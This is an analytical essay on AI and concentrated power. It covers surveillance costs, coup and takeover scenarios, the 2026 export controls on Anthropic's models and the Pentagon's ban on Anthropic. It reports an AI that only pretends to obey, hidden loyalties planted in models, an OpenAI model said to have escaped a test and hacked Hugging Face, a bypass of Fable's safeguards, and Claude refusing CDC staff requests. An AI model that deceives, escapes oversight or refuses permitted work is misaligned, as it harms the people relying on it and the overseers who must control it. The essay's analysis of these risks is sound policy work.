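8,640 images × 1,000 tokens × 365 days = about 3.15 billion tokens per camera a year

3.15 billion tokens × $0.10 per million = about $315 per camera a year

$315 × 100 million cameras = about $31.5 billion a year

Patel rounds this to $30 billion, so his arithmetic is correct, but his inputs are less certain. A person can walk past a camera in under ten seconds, and processing one image per second would raise the bill to $315 billion. The estimate also leaves out the cost of generating text about each image and of collecting and storing the footage. A government would first need access to cameras that belong to shops and homeowners. But few governments would need every camera. Watching the million that cover government buildings, stations and the sites of likely protests would cost about $315 million a year.

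If human guards did the watching instead, and each could watch 50 screens, covering 100 million cameras would take 2 million guards on duty at all times, or 8.4 million working 40-hour weeks. At $40,000 each, their wages would come to $336 billion a year, more than ten times Patel's figure. The government would also have to find 8.4 million people willing to do the work and keep quiet about it.

Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the cost from $31.5 billion to $315 million in two years. Even if the price only halved each year, the cost would drop below $1 billion after five years. A wealthy state could afford that, so the high cost will not protect people's privacy for long.

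Laws might still prevent mass surveillance. Schneier and Penney (2026) argue in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* that governments can ban facial recognition, limit how long anyone keeps data, and break up the alliances between states and technology companies that make such surveillance possible. These measures would work best against agencies that obey the law. Patel is more pessimistic, partly because he expects open-weight models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest, after which no company could prevent it by refusing to help.

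### Power without a coup

Hadshar has also described how a small group could take over the important decisions while elections, legislatures and courts carry on. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines candidates competing for votes by offering material benefits to people AI is making rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes. This takeover involves no military coup, and voters may be content.

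Her written account includes a longer scenario. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security software, data analysis and AI advisers. Three years later the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. He drops the idea after the council's economic models forecast collapse if he blocks it. By 2035 Apex's leaders and their partners could take over the council, but they don't need to, because their AI drafts most of its proposals and evaluates the options.

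Besides an outright power grab, Hadshar sees two forces that could lead to such an outcome, one of them economic. Governments today have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken. Countries that live on oil revenue often become less accountable to their people for a similar reason. Strikes would also lose their power, because workers' labour would no longer be needed.

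A small group could also gain power because other people are too confused to notice. People may come to rely on AI advisers to understand fast-moving events, and those advisers may favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody thought carefully about how training would skew them. Voters who cannot tell that power is shifting will not organise against it. Hadshar regards this as the least studied part of the argument, and calls the economic routes quite speculative.

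Courts and elections would also struggle to keep up. If a company's AI can restructure an industry in three months, a court ruling that takes two years will come too late to change the outcome, even if the judges are independent and the law is unchanged.

This version is harder to prove or prevent than a coup because nobody breaks the law. It is also hard to distinguish from the influence large companies already have. They draft legislation and fund research, and most people don't regard that as the end of democracy. Hadshar's claim is about the degree of influence, so it depends on how completely AI replaces human work, which nobody knows yet.

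### Would the machines obey?

Someone who relies on AI to stage a coup needs it to work at the decisive moment, and current systems are not that reliable, as OpenAI's scrapping of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. Robots that froze or attacked the wrong people halfway through would be worse for the plotter than human accomplices.

Forethought replies that the danger exists whether or not researchers manage to make AI trustworthy. If they succeed, whoever controls the AI can make it loyal to themselves. If they fail without realising it, a plotter might use AI that only pretends to obey, and the coup might succeed, at least until the AI turned against the plotter. Visibly unreliable AI would be a deterrent, and Hadshar agrees that fear of it could put some people off.

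The objection therefore holds as long as AI keeps failing in obvious ways. But every customer wants those failures fixed, so developers will work hard to remove this obstacle for ordinary commercial reasons.

Training AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought recommends, could replace the check that human soldiers provide when they refuse. A robot could then refuse to fire on protesters, as the East German guards did. Patel also wants AI systems to have a firm sense of right and wrong, but he notes that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment." An army may not accept robots that choose which orders to follow, and whoever writes the robots' principles gains power over which orders they refuse.

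### Would rivals and staff notice?

Anyone who tried to raise a private army today would need thousands of people and several years, and someone would reveal the plan. Forethought argues that AI could do the designing and manufacturing without anyone present who might blow the whistle. But a chief executive would first have to remove the people who might object, and until they were gone they could see what was happening. Even in the scenario with the drone factories, suppliers, investors and regulators would know that the factories existed, though they would have to work out what the owner meant to do with them.

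Rival developers are another safeguard. If several companies have AI of similar quality, they can examine one another's products and help the government defend itself. Forethought accepts that the danger is much greater when one project is far ahead, but it still sees a serious risk when there are several projects. A developer with a lead of six months, or about 7 points on Epoch's index, could hardly overpower a state that can buy nearly the same AI from someone else.

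The argument therefore holds only if the lead is much larger. AI that rapidly improves itself or a government that merged its country's AI developers could create such a lead. Hadshar concedes that self-improvement might be weak or fizzle out, in which case competitors would catch up. She also expects people who hold power now, including voters and the press, to resist newcomers if they can see what is happening.

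The remedies can conflict. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight of AI companies may make a takeover by a company less likely but a takeover by officials more likely. She co-wrote the coup report, and somebody who rejects her starting assumptions would probably object more strongly.

### How quickly will armies automate?

Armies buy equipment slowly and test it for years. When Forethought published its report, military AI was designed to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. Patel expects AIs to make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private firms within 20 years, but in March 2026 he thought language models were probably not yet in use for critical missions.

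Forethought expects military competition to speed up the replacement of human soldiers with AI, because an army that keeps human soldiers may lose to one that doesn't. It also expects warnings about coups to seem theoretical compared with the threat of an enemy's new weapons. A plotter would not need the whole army, it adds, since a few battalions have been enough to carry out coups in the past.

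That precedent is weaker than it looks. A few battalions succeeded because the other soldiers chose to stay out, often because they expected the coup to win. Human troops might react differently to machines that had seized the capital for a company executive or a president acting illegally. If they resisted, the plotter would have to defeat or deceive them, which would take either many more robots or something like the compromised AI adviser. Slow automation therefore gives substantial protection against the military routes, but it does not prevent an elected leader from using AI for surveillance, propaganda and selective prosecution.

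### No one has done it yet

Nobody has staged the kind of AI-enabled coup that Forethought describes. This is only weak evidence about the future, because such a coup would require technology nobody has built. But without a precedent, the argument rests on how plausible each step is, and there is partial evidence for some steps.

| Step | What exists now | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A few people have better AI than everyone else | Restricted models and models that companies use only internally | A lead so large that rivals and auditors can't check the leader's work |
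| AI replaces the staff of powerful institutions | AI that contributes to AI development | A company or ministry that can do without most of its people |
| Someone hides a loyalty in a model | Small demonstrations by researchers | A loyalty that lasts for generations of models and passes military tests |
| A government watches everyone | AI that answers questions about video, and combined camera and personal data in China | Continuous analysis of every camera in a country |
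| AI takes control by force | Military AI that works under human operators | Robots that can defeat or replace an army |

A route to power that requires several uncertain steps is less likely to succeed than any one of those steps. If a route has five steps and each has an even chance, the whole route has about a 3% chance. But this calculation treats the steps as independent, and Forethought argues that each makes the others easier. For example, a project with a large lead would find it easier to hide a loyalty in its AI systems and to become the army's main supplier. A plotter also has several routes to try, which raises the chance that one succeeds.

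The risk depends largely on when AI could replace most human work, and experts' estimates vary with how the question is worded. Hadshar cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047. When the question was about automating every human occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

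## How could a government misuse its power to regulate AI?

A government can misuse AI without building or running any, because it has power over the companies that do. To keep dangerous systems away from criminals, a regulator may need to refuse or delay a model's release, and to withdraw permission if someone later finds a flaw. It may demand to see unreleased models. It must also be able to investigate companies and threaten them with penalties, or they could ignore it. A government could use all of these powers just as effectively against a company that has broken no rules but has displeased the president.

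An official who delays a model out of spite can give the same explanation as one who is honestly worried, such as incomplete testing. Evidence about security threats is often secret, so outsiders may be unable to tell the difference.

### Four kinds of abuse

The most obvious abuse is to punish critics. For example, if the head of an AI company publicly opposed a war, the regulator could find reasons to keep the company's next model off the market. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, report that Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. If one model brought in a fifth of that, and its users didn't switch to the company's other models, suspending it would cost Anthropic about $26 million a day. Within eight days, the company would lose more than the $200 million maximum value of its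 Pentagon contract. A government can therefore do far more financial damage to a large AI company by suspending a model than by ending its own purchases.

Officials can also apply pressure indirectly. Patel points out that the federal government controls permits for the power plants that new data centres need, enforces antitrust law, and has contracts with the technology firms that supply Anthropic with chips and funding. It could quietly require those firms to drop Anthropic if they want to keep their contracts.

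A government might also shape what models may say. Developers have to decide how a model should answer questions about ethics and politics. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *2023* that these decisions are expression protected by the First Amendment, though he doesn't say the same about building data centres. A regulator could interfere without writing any answers itself. If it delays one model because the answers about immigration seem "biased", the developer will probably retrain the model to suit the regulator, and competitors will adjust theirs to avoid a similar delay. Users would then get different answers without learning why.

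Officials can favour friendly companies by, for example, approving their models in three weeks while making rivals wait three months. Favouritism can also happen without corruption. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes an invented story in which researchers ask a new AI safety agency for computing power to run a harmless experiment on how models work. The agency refuses without explanation, though it approves huge projects by leading AI developers and defence contractors. Those companies have dealt with the government for years, and the rules suit the requests they usually make. Favouritism like this would be hard to prove, because every applicant fills in the same form.

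Finally, a government could reserve the best systems for itself. It could use a model for intelligence work while telling the public that the model is still under review. A temporary restriction can be justified if a model can find flaws in government networks, because officials need time to repair them before attackers get a similar model. But new models arrive every few months and each may find new flaws, so officials could keep renewing the restriction. Leicht observes that control over American AI policy is already shifting from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies.

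### Could officials exploit vague terms?

Patel fears that a law written to prevent disasters would make such misuse easier. Debates about AI safety rely on terms such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" (the danger that an AI system acts on its own). He thinks these terms are so open to interpretation that putting them in a law would give a future despot "a fully loaded bazooka".

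In his examples, if a model tells users that the government's tariffs are misguided, officials could call it deceptive and forbid its release. If it refuses to help with mass surveillance, they could call it a threat to national security. If it refuses a government order because of its own sense of right and wrong, they could call that autonomy risk. Forethought wants AI systems to refuse unlawful orders as a safeguard against coups, so in this last case officials would be using a safety rule to remove that safeguard.

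Patel also points to how officials have used older laws. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a 2018 provision meant to keep parts made by the Chinese company Huawei out of American military hardware. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in the 1950s to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. He doubts that officials who stretch these laws would show restraint with a law written for AI.

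Narrow drafting addresses part of this problem. A statute can specify which harms justify government action and how likely they must be. Anthropic's draft bill does both, and a complaint about tariffs wouldn't justify action under it. Patel himself would regulate specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and would limit what governments may do with AI. He accepts that some regulation may be inevitable, but says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a government wouldn't be tempted to abuse.

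However, legislators can't list dangers that nobody has foreseen, and any general phrase they add to cover such dangers gives officials more discretion. Drafting one law narrowly also doesn't stop officials from stretching another. Patel treats the misuse of old statutes as a reason not to write a new one, but it could equally be a reason to write one. If officials can already stretch a law about Huawei parts, having no AI law does not protect companies, and a new statute could at least define when the government must leave a model alone. That would help only if the statute replaced the older powers instead of adding to them.

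### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

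Only ten days earlier, President Trump had ordered the voluntary scheme for reviewing new models.

#### The legal basis

Export-control law requires companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. An order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

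Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The first provision is an odd basis for the order, which also applied to people from countries such as Britain and Canada, including those whose work has nothing to do with military intelligence.

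It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's weights or code, and a Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The government might reply that a user could train a copy of the model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a method called distillation. The essay doubts that this would be enough, because the same regulations don't count a finished computer program as controlled technology in this sense, even though a skilled person can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code.

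Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal framework plausible at first sight. Some of a model's answers, such as information needed to build a cyberweapon, might themselves count as controlled technology. But he acknowledges that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

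#### The reasons given

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. An unnamed official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government's national security agencies had strengthened their defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

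These reasons would justify keeping controls for very different lengths of time. Anthropic could fix a weakness in its safeguards, and the government could repair its own networks, but foreign spies will want powerful models for as long as such models exist.

Anthropic disputed how serious the threat was. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. As the company understood it, the tester had asked Fable to read a piece of software and fix any flaws, and Fable had found a few minor, already known ones. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard across the industry would stop almost every new release.

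The government still had a serious security case. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so if the report came from Amazon, hostility to Anthropic is unlikely to have motivated it. An official who waits for proof of a successful attack will act too late. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that frontier AI, with its civilian and military uses, is exactly the kind of technology they exist to control. The order's breadth also had some logic, because a foreign agent could hide being Chinese.

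The two sides disagreed about what the test had shown, and there was no accepted standard for settling the question. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that the order was not based on any formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger.

#### What the two sides negotiated

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and daily talks followed. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, and said that suitable safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but the letter gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

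Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic promised to work more closely with the government on pre-release testing, information sharing and research. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge the severity of bypasses of a model's safeguards.

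The order thus gave the government a role in Anthropic's future releases, but the letter mentions that role too briefly for the public to tell how large it is. It may be just sensible cooperation on safety. But Anthropic agreed to it while two of its most powerful models were off the market, and a company in that position might agree to many things that no law requires.

#### Was it punishment?

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict when Commerce imposed the export controls. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls, writing that each passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

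OpenAI's treatment makes revenge a less convincing explanation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. The German broadcaster DW says officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release in this way. The administration was therefore worried about more than one company's models, although it gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request.

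The evidence shows that the government issued a sweeping order with a doubtful legal basis and little explanation, but not that officials meant to punish Anthropic. Hegseth's pleasure is some evidence of his own motives, but Lutnick signed the letter and may have acted for the reasons he gave. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it. The order lasted 18 days, and one that short can easily end before a judge rules on its legality.

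### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, and an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to use it in most official documents. Some writers, including Cato's, call the new body the Super Intelligence Task Force, but a separate unit at the Justice Department has had that name since 5 November, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports. The unit's job is to protect American AI from hostile states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, and it will work with the Force.

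Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance as members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member.

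The Force has no clear legal authority of its own. Trump's announcement did not mention any, and nothing published by the time of El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* gave it a role in enforcing the accord that six technology companies signed in September. It has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the costs of excessive regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. Under its reported charter, the Force would also examine whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

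The Force's formal role is to coordinate and advise, but its leaders have considerable power in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency investigates AI companies, Michael's department buys from them, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. A company that receives a polite request from the Force has to consider what these officials could do in those jobs if it says no. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the initiative for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

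### Threats and investigations

The Cato Institute reports Michael as saying that the administration will probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", and that the administration has a wide range of other tools. Cato suggests that this could be jawboning, in which officials use an implied threat to press a company to do something no law requires.

Michael's statement was jawboning if by cooperation he meant that companies must accept terms the government describes as voluntary, because he was then threatening to punish them for exercising a choice. If he meant that they must obey lawful orders, it was an ordinary warning about enforcement. The June controls make either the warning or the threat credible. A company that remembers them may agree to a request before the government issues an order, which leaves a court with no order to review.

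The FTC has also given AI companies reason to worry. Cato cites reports that the agency is investigating OpenAI over an incident in July, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An FTC official later told Reuters that the inquiry covers the wider industry, including Anthropic. Few people would call the inquiry itself an abuse, since a consumer protection agency has good reason to ask how a company's product came to attack another business.

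According to Cato, the FTC intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. This would be justified in some cases, such as when a company misleads customers by advertising a model as neutral after secretly training it to favour one party. But people disagree about which answers are neutral, and an agency whose head works closely with the White House could easily mistake criticism of the president for bias. Officials could therefore abuse this power, though Cato cites no case in which the FTC has punished a company for opinions its model expressed.

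Even an investigation that finds nothing can burden a company, which has to pay lawyers, hand over internal messages and explain the matter to investors. Anthropic filed documents for a proposed stock market listing in June, and a company that is selling shares has a strong incentive to settle.

### Thresholds, reasons and appeals

Cato mainly objects that companies face a growing list of duties while the government's powers remain undefined. Nobody has said which agency judges whether a company has kept its commitments, or how badly it must fail before the government may act. Cato also argues that a company can't get a court to examine the executive's reasons if the executive never publishes them.

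Companies do have legal recourse, contrary to what Cato suggests. Commerce cited specific laws in June, and Legion Legaltech sued within two weeks. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights when it told defence contractors to stop dealing with the company. That instruction is the best-documented abuse in the disputes of 2026, though the Pentagon was acting as a buyer of AI, not a regulator. Cato is right, however, that the laws Commerce cited don't say how dangerous an AI model must be before the government may restrict it.

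The administration says it wants to avoid heavy regulation. Trump has ruled out federal rules for AI, and Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with companies, the way financial regulators worked out risk models with banks. The White House denies that it approves private companies' releases, but this is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement, in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

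Leicht describes how developers can, in practice, need government approval without any law requiring it. Officials tell developers they would like to be involved in security decisions, and the developers agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models increasingly alarm them. A government may therefore keep more discretion if it passes no AI law.

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Its chief executive, Amodei, had called for such a power days before the June letter, together with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers could design models to stay just below published thresholds, but the thresholds would also give both sides something definite to argue about. If a rule had allowed Commerce to suspend a model only when it enabled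 attacks that no other public model did, Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 would have been the main question in June, and an independent laboratory could have tested it.

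## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

Governments also have power over AI companies because they buy from them. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from certain federal systems and contracts. One federal court later ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, but another upheld a ban that remains in force.

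### From contract talks to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. A Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for these customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer systems, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

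In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with the Pentagon's Emil Michael. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

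On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

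The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant an aircraft maker with a Pentagon contract could not use Claude to run its payroll.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

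Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and one of the designations on 26 March, and made her ruling final on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation and on 8 April declined to suspend the ban while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supplies during a war. The same three judges upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

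### What the two statutes require

Congress passed the older law, Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, in 2010 because it feared that foreign enemies would tamper with military technology. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, which is why Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts.

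| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who may use the power | The defence secretary, for national security systems | Executive agencies, for their contractors and subcontractors |
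| Ruling on Anthropic | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Lin concluded that Section 3252 covers secret acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly, and insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an enemy of the United States.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that FASCSA does not require one. It counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating how the product works. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", and that its manipulation of Claude was a "certainty",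 not just a risk.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and so should mean manipulation of the same hostile or deceptive kind. If a law banned people from stabbing, poisoning "or otherwise treating" a patient, few readers would think it banned surgery. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) reports that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

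National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* shows that the majority's reading could extend to other software companies. Many can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and most can change a product by sending an update. Officials could describe either ability as a supply-chain risk. They would still have to find that a ban was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both points without asking for much detail.

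### How much did the judges trust the Pentagon?

Michael had justified the designations in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines.

Anthropic answered with evidence that the government did not rebut. Once the company delivers a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot change the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government stopped relying on the claim about sabotage in mid-operation and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. Lin replied that other suppliers could do that too. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but found that it had given no reason to suspect Anthropic in particular of sabotage.

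The D.C. Circuit applied a test that was easier for the government to meet. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judges Katsas and Rao had questioned at the hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

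The majority relied on two incidents. In one, Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin's account makes this look minor, because the staff were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The other incident concerned a military operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The D.C. Circuit treated it as a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the operation. According to Lin's record, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a conversation with a software supplier. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

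This is weak evidence that Claude would fail in battle. But the majority's concern applies even if Anthropic has no hidden off switch, because a company that writes a restriction into a contract can also train its next model to follow it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as saying that a defence system might then "fail to engage". Testing would reduce this danger, though no test can cover every situation soldiers might face.

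### Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions?

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's public statements about AI safety and that the government had harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the government had acted because of those statements.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements. Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become hostile "through the press". The punishment was also much broader than the supposed danger. The risk that Claude might fail during a military operation doesn't explain why the National Endowment for the Arts should stop using it. The government also argued in court that Anthropic might have secretly altered its models whatever the contract said, which Lin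 took as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

The D.C. Circuit attributed the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic to the failed contract talks. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic's critical articles appeared. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, because he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted his terms, not if it stopped criticising him. Michael's optimistic email of 4 March also supports it, because the email is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage but makes sense if the Pentagon mainly wanted the two restrictions gone.

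The contract dispute explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but less well why the president banned the company from the whole government or why Hegseth told thousands of private companies to have nothing to do with it. The government did not defend Hegseth's boycott on its merits and conceded that no statute authorised it. The courts may have disagreed partly because Lin ruled on all these measures, while the D.C. Circuit ruled on the narrower exclusion from defence work.

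A company that refuses to allow a particular use of its product may also have less legal protection than one that criticises the government. If the D.C. Circuit is right, officials can't lawfully exclude a supplier for saying that autonomous weapons are dangerous, but they can exclude it for refusing to let them use its product in such weapons.

The courts also disagreed about when Anthropic should have been able to respond. Lin held that it should have had the chance before the government acted, because nothing urgent prevented this and Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistakes about its technology. The D.C. Circuit thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, says that the judges pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of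 the dispute. In a brief published by Courthouse News (2026), Anthropic's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the company did not receive the Pentagon's written determination until 19 March, 16 days after the date on it.

### The case for the Pentagon

Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do. If a company can add its own limits, a private firm that voters can't remove decides which lawful operations go ahead. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control over the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

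A company's usage rules can also make a weapon less dependable, even if the company rarely invokes them. Software is often built into other products, so a commander may not know that a targeting tool depends on Claude until it refuses a request. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Someone facing an incoming missile can't wait for that approval. Lin found no evidence, however, that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage rules.

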